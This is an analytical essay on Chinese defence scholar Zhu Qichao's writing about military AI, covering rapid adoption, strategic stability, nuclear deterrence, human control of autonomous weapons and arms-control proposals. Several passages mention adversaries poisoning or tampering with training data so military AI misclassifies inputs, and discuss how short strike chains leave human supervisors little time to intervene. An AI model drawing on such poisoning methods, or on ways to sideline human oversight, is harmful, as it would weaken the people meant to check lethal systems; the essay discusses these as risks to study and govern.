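# Zhu Qichao on military AI, strategic stability and arms control

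## Zhu Qichao, his university and the terms of the debate

Zhu Qichao (朱启超) is a Chinese scholar of defence technology and strategy at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects war and relations between the major powers. He argues that China must bring AI into its defence and national security work quickly, but also that military AI creates dangers which states have to manage jointly, starting with talks between China, the United States and Russia.

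Zhu and Wang (2023) took both positions in a short newspaper piece, *军用人工智能国际安全治理亟待加强* ("International security governance of military AI urgently needs strengthening"). It was written days after a summit in The Hague where more than 60 states, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding call for responsible military use of AI. Zhu and Wang argued that military use of AI is unavoidable because armed forces have often been the first to use technologies with disruptive potential, so they called for rules and consultation rather than abstention. Two years later, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu recommended both faster adoption at home and shared governance abroad.

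On 7 May 2020, PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, argued that AI systems are not yet robust or predictable, but that they may bring a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind its rival. Each therefore takes steps that look risky even to itself. The newspaper called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses sensibly, given what it expects of the other, and both end up worse off than if they had held back together. If that is right, rapid adoption by China is one of the causes of the danger that Zhu wants states to manage. This doesn't mean that he contradicts himself, since the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons against each other for decades while negotiating limits on them.

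### Posts and research

Zhu's career can be traced mainly through the author notes in his publications. The earliest, from late 2019, is in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war") (Zhu and Long, 2019). Zhu was then director of the Institute of National Security and Military Strategy in NUDT's College of Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies, and a researcher (研究员, a senior grade roughly equal to full professor) in the university's think tank on national defence science and technology strategy.

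By February 2023 he was the think tank's deputy director. That June, CGTN's *Expert* (2023), a short video from the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, introduced him as a professor and deputy director of the "Center for National Defense Technology and Strategic Studies", probably the same body under another English name. His 2025 article lists him as director, so he was promoted between June 2023 and the article's publication.

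These notes do not include his degrees or any military rank. PLA universities employ both civilians and officers, and it is unclear from the notes which he is. A different Zhu Qichao lectures in marketing at Central South University and has published on how consumers judge AI plagiarism.

Zhu's research on autonomous weapons draws on *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the US directive on autonomy in weapons. Zhu translated the book with Wang Shu and Long Kun, who was then a master's student at NUDT, and the Chinese edition came out in 2019. A review that Zhu and Long published that year discusses the book's treatment of strategic stability, the ethics of war, humanitarian law and arms control, topics Zhu has returned to since. The 2025 article is broader, covering intelligence analysis, border monitoring and infrastructure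 protection as well as combat.

### The National University of Defense Technology

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is directly under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Its prospectus for doctoral applicants, *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (2025), traces the university to the PLA Military Engineering Institute, which opened in Harbin in 1953 with General Chen Geng as its first president and political commissar. The school later moved to Changsha, where it became a university of defence science and technology in 1978. It is the only military institution admitted to Project 985, a state programme to build up a small group of elite universities.

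In July 2017, after the university was reorganised, Xi formally instructed NUDT to be a centre for training a new type of military personnel and for home-grown innovation in defence technology, to follow world trends in military technology closely, and to work on the most important core technologies. Zhu's think tank is therefore part of an engineering university whose mission was set at the top of the chain of command. The National Defense University in Beijing, a separate institution despite its similar name, educates senior commanders, and its professors also appear at international forums. *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026) reports remarks by one of them, Major General Meng Xiangqing, at a security conference in Singapore.

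Someone in Zhu's position can publish more about the risks of military AI than an outsider might expect. The same *PLA Daily* page that described the prisoner's dilemma also carried warnings that AI might greatly weaken human supervision of war or end it altogether, and that algorithms trained on large amounts of data remain fragile when an enemy poisons the data. Since the military's own newspaper prints such warnings, they are not a sign of dissent in China.

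Zhu is more specific about foreign military systems than about China's. The many systems named in his 2025 article are foreign, including American targeting software, an armed four-legged robot of the US Marine Corps and planned South Korean test units. When a reporter raised China's own progress in 2024, as Guo (2024) recounts in *人工智能武器成“香会”讨论热点* ("AI weapons become a hot topic at the Shangri-La Dialogue"), Zhu replied, without naming any system, that it was fairly fast and that China takes unmanned equipment to joint exercises.

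Chinese military academics also write under political conventions. Zhu and Long close their review by objecting that Scharre calls Syria and Iraq rogue states, uses the Japanese name for the islands that China calls Diaoyu, and describes China as heading towards a surveillance dystopia. A Chinese military academic could hardly let those passages go by without comment, so we learn little about Zhu in particular from the objections. The praise is more informative, because no convention required them to credit Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, with a concern for humanity as a whole that reaches beyond his own country's viewpoint.

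Speaking abroad differs slightly from publishing at home. In May 2025 an unnamed military expert told Global Times (2025), a Party-run newspaper, that everyone in a Chinese military delegation at an international dialogue represents the armed forces, whatever their rank or title. The expert was referring to foreign and defence policy and China's core interests, on which delegates do keep to a common line. The remark is weak grounds for treating every sentence in a scholar's journal article as an official position.

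### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war

Chinese military writers place AI in a sequence of three forms of war, and Zhu's case for speed is easiest to understand with that sequence in mind. Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* ("The impact of AI on military affairs as seen by the PLA"), sets out the reasoning behind the first two, which comes from *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. In this account, war has three ingredients: matter, energy and information. In mechanized war (机械化), armies win with matter and energy, by physically destroying the enemy's people and equipment. Advances in information and communications technology then made information more important, which led to informatized war (信息化). *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes informatization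 in practice as using information technology to improve command and control, guide precision strikes and operate in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct their forces.

Intelligentized war (智能化) is the third form. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, reports that PLA authors expect AI and human officers to share command, each covering the other's weaknesses. They expect unmanned craft to do most of the fighting at the front while people set strategy and direct campaigns from the rear. They also expect the battlefield to spread into virtual space, including the perceptions of enemy leaders and commanders. In these writings, whether the step from the second form to the third amounts to a revolution depends on how far AI develops.

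The term entered the highest level of official language in October 2017. In his speech to the 19th Party Congress, Xi called on the PLA to speed up military intelligentization while also achieving basic mechanization and making progress in informatization by 2020. Three months earlier, in his instruction to NUDT, he had spoken of winning informatized local wars. In its defence white paper of July 2019, the government applied the term to war itself as well as to the modernization of the forces. It described war as evolving towards informatized forms, with intelligentized war on the horizon, and conceded that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing.

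Since late 2020 the official formula has been the integrated development of all three. Xi returned to the theme at the Party Congress of October 2022, and Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, regards intelligentization as the focus of China's recent military reforms. The sequence is a theory of where war is going and a programme for getting there, not a description of what the PLA can do now. When Zhu calls for rapid adoption in 2025, he is pressing for a policy that the leadership had announced eight years earlier.

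### Stability, retaliation and unofficial talks

His other position, on shared risk, relies on the idea of *strategic stability*, which twentieth-century strategists devised for nuclear weapons, as Zhu and Long note. It means that nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or to race for more arms. Zhu and Long define it more loosely, as a condition in which the existing peace holds. They distinguish first-strike stability from crisis stability, whereas Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI armament on China-US strategic stability"), distinguish crisis stability from arms-race stability. Two Chinese authors who both say that AI threatens strategic stability may therefore have different dangers in mind.

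*PLA Daily* gave an example of how stability could fail. Within moments of a war starting, an AI system identifies targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans a fast, precise strike on them. The opponent now has far less time to understand what is happening and to decide. Knowing this in advance, it becomes more inclined to strike first. Neither side wanted a larger war, and the pressure to strike first comes entirely from having less time.

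*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden at sea, since an enemy can destroy every base on land and still face its missiles. Zhu and Long explain that first-strike stability rests on this capability. Each side fears a retaliation it could not bear, and neither can destroy the other's means of striking back, so neither dares to attack first. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends entirely on forces that would survive an attack. A technology that seemed able to find the submarines would be dangerous even if nobody used it, because the side that owned the submarines could no longer count on having time to wait.

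The word *autonomous* causes as much confusion as *stability*. Scharre's definition, which Zhu and Long adopt for their discussion, covers a weapon that can search for a target, decide to engage it and attack it, all without human help. They particularly recommend his classification of systems by the human's role. A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for a person's authorisation. A supervised one, such as the American Aegis air-defence system, acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous one, for which Scharre's example is the Israeli Harpy drone, needs no person after launch. States have not agreed on which of these the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" covers, so it is also unclear which weapons calls for human control apply to.

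*Track II dialogue* means policy talks between unofficial participants from different states, usually scholars and retired officials. Track I talks are the formal kind, between diplomats and other government representatives. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that people can speak candidly in Track II talks when their governments might not be able to. The best-known example on AI is the dialogue between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution in Washington. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, the two institutions have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and issued three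 reports on terminology alone.

CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* lists a retired senior colonel who had taught at the National Defense University among the Chinese participants, so the unofficial channel has some connection to the military. It has also been steadier than the official one. The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their leaders did not agree to restart intergovernmental talks until May 2026. In their 2023 article, Zhu and Wang name the Tsinghua centre as one of the Chinese organisers of such exchanges, with partners in the United States, the European Union, India, Indonesia and Malaysia. They ask the major powers themselves to adopt confidence-building measures, steps such as a hotline or advance notification that make it harder for one state to misread another.

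### Zhu's main texts and interviews on AI

- **2019:** Chinese translation of Scharre's *Army of None*, with Wang Shu and Long Kun.
- **Late 2019:** review of the same book in *China International Strategy Review*, with Long Kun.
- **20 February 2023:** opinion article in *Global Times* on governing military AI, with Wang Wenjia.
- **4 June 2023:** video interview with CGTN, calling for more international cooperation on AI and security.
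- **3 June 2024:** interview with *Global Times* during the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference in Singapore.
- **2025:** "AI Empowerment of National Security", in issue 9 of *Frontiers*, the academic edition of the journal *People's Forum*.

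## The case for using AI in war and national security

Zhu was probably writing about intelligentized war nine months before Xi used the term at the Party Congress. On 23 January 2017, PLA Daily published 人工智能叩开智能化战争大门 ("Artificial intelligence opens the door to intelligentized warfare"). Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, an American study of the PLA's plans for AI, credits the article to Zhu, Wang Jingling and Li Daguang in four notes, and to Li alone, a professor at the National Defense University, in a fifth. The longer byline is probably right, since she repeats it and identifies Zhu by his post at NUDT, but we can't tell from it which ideas were his.

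Kania draws three points from the article. The first is that data is the strategic resource of the information age, and AI makes it more valuable by letting people mine it. The second is that automatically combining readings from many sensors could give commanders a better picture of the battlefield. The third is that the purpose of using AI in command is to gain an advantage over the enemy in information and decisions. These points would not have surprised military readers in early 2017. The year before, Google's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and PLA researchers, some of them from NUDT, had met to discuss what the match meant for command. Many took AlphaGo's ability to plan in Go as a sign that machines might one day help plan military campaigns.

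### Three failures of human judgement

By 2025 Zhu had widened the subject from war to national security as a whole. He opens his article by citing a Central Committee call for technology to strengthen national security and Xi's instruction to advance AI while improving its oversight. Given these policies, someone writing in an official journal could hardly argue against adopting AI, but Zhu can still argue about why it helps and what must accompany it.

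Zhu starts by saying that two views of AI don't fully explain what it does for national security. "Technological instrumentalism" treats AI as a tool that makes security work more efficient, while "risk-originalism" treats it mainly as a new kind of threat. He doesn't develop the objection much, but the rest of the article suggests his reasons. He thinks AI changes who makes decisions and which states are powerful, whereas a mere tool would leave the institutions using it as they were. States would also have little reason to compete for AI if it were mainly a threat.

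Zhu's case for AI rests mainly on the weaknesses of human decision-making. He argues that officials face more information than they can process. Bureaucracies filter reports on the way up, so leaders work from incomplete and distorted information, and departments hold data that others never see. These "information silos", he says, have in some ways become worse in the digital era. Decision-makers also rely on past experience and on one another's opinions, which leads whole groups to make the same mistake. He calls the combination a "bounded rationality trap", after the idea in economics that people reason with limited time, knowledge and attention. He attributes these failures to traditional government in general, not to China's in particular, although China is where he wants to use AI to correct them.

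AI can plausibly help with data overload. Satellite images can be too numerous for people to sort, and Kania reports that the PLA's modernization had produced so much sensor data that processing it became a bottleneck for commanders.

Distorted reporting is a harder problem. An algorithm can combine only the data that departments hand over, and Kania warns that the PLA may struggle to fuse its data because the services and bureaucracies keep it separate. The silos that Zhu wants AI to break down could therefore stop it from working. Leaders would first have to order the departments to share, and a good part of the benefit would come from that order. Zhu doesn't discuss the risk that a clearer picture at the top might encourage PLA commanders to bypass their subordinates and direct small units themselves more often. According to Kania, information technology had already made this habit worse.

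Zhu's argument is weakest on group bias. He writes that machine learning finds patterns people miss and so avoids confirmation bias and groupthink, but in the same article he warns that neural networks nobody can explain may conceal systematic biases. A model trained on an organisation's past judgements will tend to learn the bad ones too. This is a particular problem for the PLA, which, as Kania points out, lacks combat experience and has trouble getting data on how an opponent would fight. Its models would have to learn a good deal from exercises and simulations designed by the organisation whose bias they are meant to correct.

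Zhu writes that security decisions used to rest on expert experience and limited data, but now rest on data, optimising algorithms and human supervision. In some settings, he says, AI systems have gone from aids to "decision-making subjects" that take a direct part in operational decisions. His examples are the automatic blocking of cyberattacks and the dynamic deployment of troops.

I don't think these two belong together, and the difference matters for how far the claim goes.

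The cyber example is a good argument for letting a machine act, because a cyberattack can spread faster than anyone can read the alert, and a wrongly blocked connection is easy to restore. Troop deployment needs a separate argument, which Zhu doesn't supply. Moving troops takes hours, so a commander has time to look at the plan, and the other side may read the movement as preparation for an attack.

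His phrase is close to the shared command that Iida found PLA authors expecting. It fits less easily with *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, the headline of a commentary that the Party journal *Qiushi* ran the following year under the pen name Wen Ping (2026).

### The fear of falling behind

Zhu's other argument for speed is that AI widens the gap in power between states. Those that lead in AI gain deterrence and bargaining power, while those that depend on foreign technology become more vulnerable. He sees a chance for China of "overtaking on the curve", as a driver passes a rival on a bend. The phrase was already in use in the PLA. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, using it in 2017 and warning that whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted.

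This argument has some force because the PLA failed to keep pace when information technology changed war, and Kania describes a fear of another "generational gap" with American forces. A military that waits until AI is reliable may find that its rival has spent those years learning how to use it. Most of the doubts about Zhu's diagnosis don't weaken the argument, since a rival could gain from AI even if it made no one wiser. But Washington can reason the same way, which is how the prisoner's dilemma described in PLA Daily begins.

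### Gotham and Deep Green

Most of Zhu's evidence is American. The software company Palantir built Gotham in response to the separate data systems that US intelligence agencies were running at the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhu says it combines text, coordinates and live imagery into one picture, then produces threat assessments and suggested plans for commanders. He writes that it made counter-terrorism intelligence far more efficient, but gives no figure. On Palantir's work in Ukraine, he quotes the company's chief executive, who was describing his own product when he compared the power of algorithmic warfare to that of tactical nuclear weapons used against conventional ones.

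Deep Green is a weaker example, because Zhu's account offers much more evidence of what the American military wanted than of what it got. Zhu writes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the project "in recent years". Kania places it in the mid-2000s, and the American descriptions she cites date from mid-2008, about seventeen years before Zhu's article. The software was supposed to generate courses of action, evaluate them and estimate where each decision would lead, so that a commander could keep acting faster than the enemy could respond. Zhu adds that it has since evolved into an "Intelligent Assistant to the Chief of Staff" at the Pentagon, but he doesn't explain what the assistant does or whether any unit uses it.

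One possible example came from Zhu's own university, NUDT. Kania collected Chinese press reports about Liu Zhong, an engineer there whose team had worked since 2006 on making the PLA's command systems more automated. By December 2015 the team had reportedly finished a new system, and some units had received it, at least on trial. Admirers called it an "external brain" for commanders, but the reports gave too little detail for Kania to establish how much it could do. Zhu, who tends to name only foreign systems, doesn't mention it.

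### From sensor to weapon in under a minute

Zhu's most specific claim concerns Project Convergence, a series of US Army exercises. He writes that four AI systems (Rainmaker, Prometheus, Firestorm and Shot) helped connect many reconnaissance sensors to precision weapons, and that the time from finding a target to hitting it fell from several hours to less than a minute. He doesn't explain what each system did, which year's exercise he means or what the target was.

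The steps in such a chain are much the same whether people or software carry them out. A sensor detects something, and an analyst or a program identifies and locates it. The report goes to a headquarters, where staff compare it with other reports and decide whether the target is worth attacking. They look for a weapon that is in range, has ammunition and can fire without endangering their own side. A commander approves the attack, and the order goes to a crew, who fire the weapon. When people do this by hand, they can spend much of the time waiting, because messages queue and one headquarters has to reach another. Software can't do much to shorten the weapon's flight time, but it can compare reports and match weapons to targets in seconds, then pass the result on at once.

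People can intervene at several points. Before the operation, commanders can set what counts as a target and where weapons may be used. Once it has begun, someone can check the identification and approve or refuse the attack, and some weapons allow a recall after launch. A chain of less than a minute squeezes the checks in the middle. A missile flying at one kilometre a second takes forty seconds to reach a target forty kilometres away. If the minute really ends with the hit, everything else has to happen in the other twenty seconds. An officer can press a button in that time, but can hardly find out whether the software is right. (The English version of Zhu's article is an unofficial translation, so "hit" may be a loose rendering, and the clock may stop when the weapon fires.)

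On the same numbers, a proper check could preserve most of the time saved. If the old chain took three hours and the new one takes a minute, the army saves 179 minutes. If an officer then gets ten minutes to examine the target, the army still saves 169 minutes, or 94 per cent of the original gain. That delay seems easy to accept for a bridge or a depot. It is much harder to accept for a missile launcher that will have moved by then, or against an opponent whose own chain takes one minute. Zhu describes the chain as "assisted decision-making", which implies that a person still decides, but he doesn't discuss how long that person should have.

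Even if the figure is exact, it measures speed, while Zhu's diagnosis was about poor judgement. A force that strikes within a minute can still hit the wrong target, and it has less time to notice the mistake. To support his diagnosis, Zhu would need cases in which commanders using AI made better choices than commanders without it, and he gives none.

### The costs and Zhu's remedies

Zhu is fairly open about the risks. As algorithms grow more complex, people find it harder to see how a system reached its decision. Several systems that adapt to one another may behave in ways that nobody predicted. He also mentions that federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, can leak information, because the updates they exchange can reveal some of the data they meant to protect. In power grids and other infrastructure, more automatic protection increases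 dependence on software that may fail in new ways. He calls the political risk the "algorithmic governance paradox". AI makes security decisions more precise, but if nobody can explain a decision, the usual ways of holding officials to account may stop working.

Zhu's first remedy is for China to end its dependence on others for chip manufacturing and algorithmic frameworks, and to develop algorithms that people can explain and that resist interference. He also recommends grading supervision according to how AI is used, with a "negative list" for core areas of national security. In Chinese regulation, a negative list normally sets out what is forbidden or restricted and leaves the rest open. He would apply algorithm audits, data rules and ethical review throughout the process, with a testing scheme that leaves room for experiments.

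Self-reliance protects China against a foreign supplier that cuts off chips or tampers with them, and it can make audits more thorough by giving auditors access to the whole system. But it does little to reduce opacity, because a neural network trained in China on Chinese chips is no easier to understand than one trained elsewhere. Of the measures on Zhu's list, explainable algorithms and audits address opacity most directly. They work best before a system enters service or after something has gone wrong, because nobody has time to read an explanation during a chain that takes less than a minute.

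Graded supervision is sensible because blocking a cyberattack is very different from moving troops, and it would allow strict rules for one and loose rules for the other. But how well it works depends on the grades, which Zhu doesn't set. He puts nothing on the negative list and doesn't say who would write it, or whether auditors from outside the armed forces could inspect military systems. He also doesn't say which officer would answer for a decision that a machine helped to make, which leaves the accountability problem largely unresolved.

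Zhu recommends formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The proof covers only the conditions in that specification. Chinese engineers can't specify how a secret American system will behave in a crisis, and they can't test the two countries' systems together. Because domestic remedies can't address the danger of such systems interacting, Zhu has to look to talks with other states.

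## Strategic stability, human control and limits on military AI

Zhu wrote about the dangers of military AI almost as early as he wrote about its benefits. In June 2017, days after AlphaGo beat China's top Go player, Ke Jie, he published a short article in China Daily, *AI and the next revolution in military defense*. In it, Zhu (2017) asked how to deal with the security problems that would follow if armed forces misused AI. In 2019 he and Long Kun published the article *How will artificial intelligence impact Sino–US relations?* In their review of *Army of None* that year, they explained why nuclear powers that can retaliate do not attack each other.

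Other Chinese authors explain more fully how AI could upset that balance. Su and Yuan (2023), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, translated work by many of them in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. They quote Long several times but do not quote Zhu.

### How AI could weaken deterrence

A mobile missile launcher survives by moving and hiding. Satellites and drones may photograph it, but the images help an attacker only if someone examines them before the launcher moves. Software that searches every image as it arrives could keep track of the launcher. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing wrote in 2021 that an advanced state could in this way find, track and destroy hidden launchers, and might hope to eliminate an opponent's nuclear force in a single strike. Zhang Dongdong added in 2022 that the attacker could do much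 of this with conventional weapons. That increases the danger, because a government that would never use nuclear weapons first might still consider a conventional strike on another country's nuclear weapons.

Better tracking could greatly increase an attacker's chance of destroying all of a country's launchers. Suppose a country has 50 launchers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack. On average, ten survive, and the attacker has about a one in 70,000 chance of destroying all 50. If better tracking cuts each launcher's chance of survival to 5 per cent, the average falls to 2.5 and the attacker's chance of destroying them all rises to about one in 13. Nobody sane would start a war at the first odds, but in a desperate crisis, a leader who expected to be attacked anyway might be tempted by the second.

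It is also generous to assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. The launchers probably share a design and a training manual, so a program that has learned to spot one has learned much of what it needs to spot the rest. In the extreme case, tracking works against either all of them or none. A 20 per cent chance of survival then still gives an average of ten survivors, but there is an 80 per cent chance that none survive.

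Most of the owner's possible responses alarm the other side. If each launcher has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, the owner needs 200 to expect ten survivors, and its rival will see a fourfold build-up. It could instead keep missiles ready to fire at short notice, which is cheaper but makes a mistaken launch more likely.

Much of this could happen even if the tracking didn't work very well. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, whom Su and Yuan also quote, argued in 2019 that AI could have such effects just by making retaliation less credible, without destroying the basis of deterrence. Leaders who doubt that their missiles would survive are under pressure to use them early, and they may have very little time to decide.

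The information they decide on may also be wrong. Chen, Ge and Song warn that people find it hard to step in and stop a false alarm from an automated warning system. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting, writing in 2022, worry that an enemy could alter the data such a system relies on. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system learns to misclassify its inputs. This would be hard to detect in peacetime, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test the system on.

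### Which steps are Zhu's

Zhu has signed a document that states the first premise of this argument, that the ability to retaliate deters an attack. In his 2025 article, he writes that AI shortens the time needed to assess a strategic situation and is changing the "time window" for judging threats, but he presents this as an improvement. His warnings about opaque and interacting systems aren't specific to nuclear weapons, though his call for algorithms that resist interference is close to the worry about corrupted data.

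Zhu doesn't argue in that article that AI will expose mobile launchers, that China's retaliation is in doubt or that anyone will feel pressure to strike first. Long has gone further in work without Zhu. With Wen Lihao in 2020, he described how AI could improve the guidance of nuclear missiles and the systems that track targets. With Xu Nengwu in 2022, he called on nuclear states to sign agreements that prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. These views are those of Long and his other co-authors, not Zhu's, although Zhu and Long have written a lot together.

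Zhu may have had other subjects in mind in 2025. It would also be awkward for a military academic to write that an enemy might soon be able to find China's missiles. Su and Yuan observe that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on China's competitors, and Zhu's silence is consistent with this.

### The case that deterrence holds

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong disagreed with most of this in 2020. They accepted that AI could in theory help a major power find another's nuclear weapons, but thought this would be much harder in practice. They argued that better intelligence would not fundamentally change how many weapons survived an attack, and that AI would do little to stop the surviving missiles from getting through. Since deterrence depends on weapons surviving and reaching their targets, they thought strategic stability would stay essentially the same. They expected AI to matter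 mainly in conventional war. Cai and Dai, though concerned about bad data, took a similar view of the near future and thought no major power would have a motive to strike first.

Ding and Jiang reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. They argue that America's use of AI in its weapons, which they see spreading from conventional to nuclear arms, could prompt pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalate crises. Like Zhu, they recommend that China strengthen its AI-enabled forces and promote global rules.

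Jia and Wang's argument is strong for submarines, because no software can recover a submarine's position from data that no sensor has collected. The argument is weaker for launchers on land, where the images often exist and the difficulty is searching them. AI has become far better at that kind of search since 2020.

Jia and Wang also treat the United States, Russia and China alike, although the size of a country's force makes a large difference. In the invented example, a country with 500 launchers would still expect 25 to survive at a 5 per cent survival rate, and its enemy would have practically no chance of destroying them all. Su and Yuan describe China's arsenal as relatively small, if growing rapidly, so Jia and Wang's confidence is better justified for Russia than for China.

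The larger gap in Jia and Wang's case is that it concerns what would survive, while leaders act on what they believe would survive. A government can't observe how well its rival's secret tracking works. It can learn something by hunting for its own launchers in exercises, and the results might reassure or frighten it. Even if Jia and Wang are right about the hardware, the two sides' beliefs about it could still lead to a crisis.

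### What human control requires

In the signed texts discussed here, Zhu has not called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 he predicted that unmanned platforms would move from mostly remote control to a "scenario-adaptive" mode, in which they adjust to circumstances on their own. When Guo interviewed him at the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2024, he listed loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking, among the more autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. He said the growing use of AI on the battlefield was irreversible.

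The decision system Zhu describes in 2025 includes "human supervision". If he means supervision in Scharre's sense, he wants a person to watch the system and be able to step in, without requiring prior approval. He may mean something looser, since the passage covers national security decisions in general.

China's official position is close to this. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), a researcher at Tsinghua, reports in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of militarized AI and China-US cooperation in response") that ambassador Li Song submitted the government's position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference on 13 December 2021. Su and Yuan report that the position paper asks that weapons remain under human control and that states try to ensure people can suspend them at any time. A supervised weapon formally meets that standard, but in practice much depends on whether the supervisor has time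 to react. When less than a minute passes between detection and strike, the supervisor may have little chance to suspend the attack.

In July 2022 China submitted a working paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous provided that they always remain under human control. The paper gives unacceptable systems five characteristics:

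- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.

On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because it would be as dangerous to their own troops as to the enemy. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch falls outside the definition. The ban would therefore restrict China little, and it would not cover most of the weapons that worry other states. Zhu is vaguer than the government, because he offers no test for distinguishing permissible weapons from impermissible ones, but nothing he has signed contradicts its position.

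Officials have since used stronger language. In *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, a statement of 11 March 2026, the defence ministry's spokesman Jiang Bin objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions on war and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He was answering a question about American operations in Venezuela and Iran. The principle would also bind China if the government applied it to its own forces.

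A human veto isn't enough for nuclear weapons, because a machine that launches unless somebody objects could start a nuclear war before its supervisor has time to object. Su and Yuan note that the 2021 paper doesn't explicitly commit China to keeping people in charge of nuclear command. But they find broad agreement among Chinese experts and some PLA officers that AI should only assist at the strategic level and that a person must make the final decision.

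### Zhu's proposals and how to check them

In 2023 Zhu and Wang Wenjia wanted the major powers to adopt confidence-building measures. Zhu's 2025 proposals cover more institutions but are less specific about what each would do. He wants China to work through UN consultations and offer "Chinese solutions" for controlling the militarization of AI. He also wants China to use dialogue with the United States and the European Union to build "buffer zones" for managing risk, and to cooperate more closely on technical security through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO).

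States at the UN have no common definition of an autonomous weapon, so they would first have to agree on what they were limiting, and then find a way to check compliance. Arms control treaties on missiles could rely partly on counting, because silos and bombers show up in satellite photographs. But an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and engineers can turn one into the other with a software update after an inspection. To be sure which kind they were looking at, inspectors would need the code, and no army will hand over code that an enemy might use to learn how to fool its weapons.

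States could more easily check conduct, for example by showing one another how their officers approve an attack or by keeping records that investigators could examine after an accident. Li Chijiang reported in 2021 that China had repeatedly asked the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva for a scientific body to assess the military uses of new technologies. Such a body would not restrain anyone by itself, but it could start work without access to secret software, so it is probably the most practical thing China could ask for at the UN.

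Zhu argues for rapid adoption because AI is reshaping the balance of power, but the more persuasive he is about that, the less reason Washington or Beijing has to accept limits. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun argued in 2021 that arms control tends to succeed when a weapon has limited military value and terrible effects, and that its chances are very small when the weapon could decide a war. Rivals have managed to limit even decisive weapons through nuclear arms control, but nuclear weapons, unlike AI, could be counted.

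The buffer zones are more promising, although Zhu doesn't define them. The phrase suggests arrangements that give both sides time before an incident becomes a crisis. If a Chinese unmanned boat rammed an American destroyer because of a software fault, the American captain would need to know whether anyone had ordered it. A useful buffer would include a line to a Chinese officer who knows the answer and has permission to give it, and perhaps a promise by both sides to hold fire while they find out. The two governments could test the line every week. They couldn't verify the promise in advance, but each would see at once if the other broke it. Neither would have to reveal how its software works.

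The same idea fits the EU less well. The EU has no nuclear weapons and its member states command their own forces, so China would need military arrangements with individual governments such as France's. The EU could still be a useful partner on civilian standards and on trade in technology that has military uses.

BRICS and the SCO both include China, Russia and India, and the SCO also includes Pakistan. An SCO agreement could therefore cover four nuclear-armed states, some of which have fought each other in living memory. Members of either group could share methods for testing military software, or agree not to export autonomous weapons to buyers who can't control them. Customs records would offer at least a partial check on exports. But the United States belongs to neither group, so neither can address the rivalry between the United States and China. Zhu also wants to promote China's approach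 to AI governance through the "Digital Silk Road", its programme of digital projects abroad. That would extend Chinese influence, which is a different aim from limiting military AI.

Long and the other specialists make more concrete proposals. Long and Xu want people to control every nuclear launch platform and would forbid using AI-enabled unmanned vehicles to deliver nuclear weapons. Zhang and Du suggest agreements not to attack nuclear facilities with autonomous weapons. These commitments would also be hard to verify, but governments would know what they had promised.

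### Dialogues and official talks

Little is publicly recorded about Zhu's meetings with foreigners beyond his interview in Singapore and his attendance at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing. Guo (2025) reports in *人工智能成北京香山论坛热点议题* ("AI becomes a hot topic at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum") that he took part in a session there on 18 September 2025 about how changes in warfare affect international security. He told Guo afterwards that the mass use of drones was changing the costs of war and how armies win, and that military AI was about to spread rapidly through every domain from land to cyberspace.

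Zhu is not among the five authors listed in the Chinese edition of the 2026 report from the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue. He and Wang praised such exchanges in 2023, but this doesn't show that he attended them.

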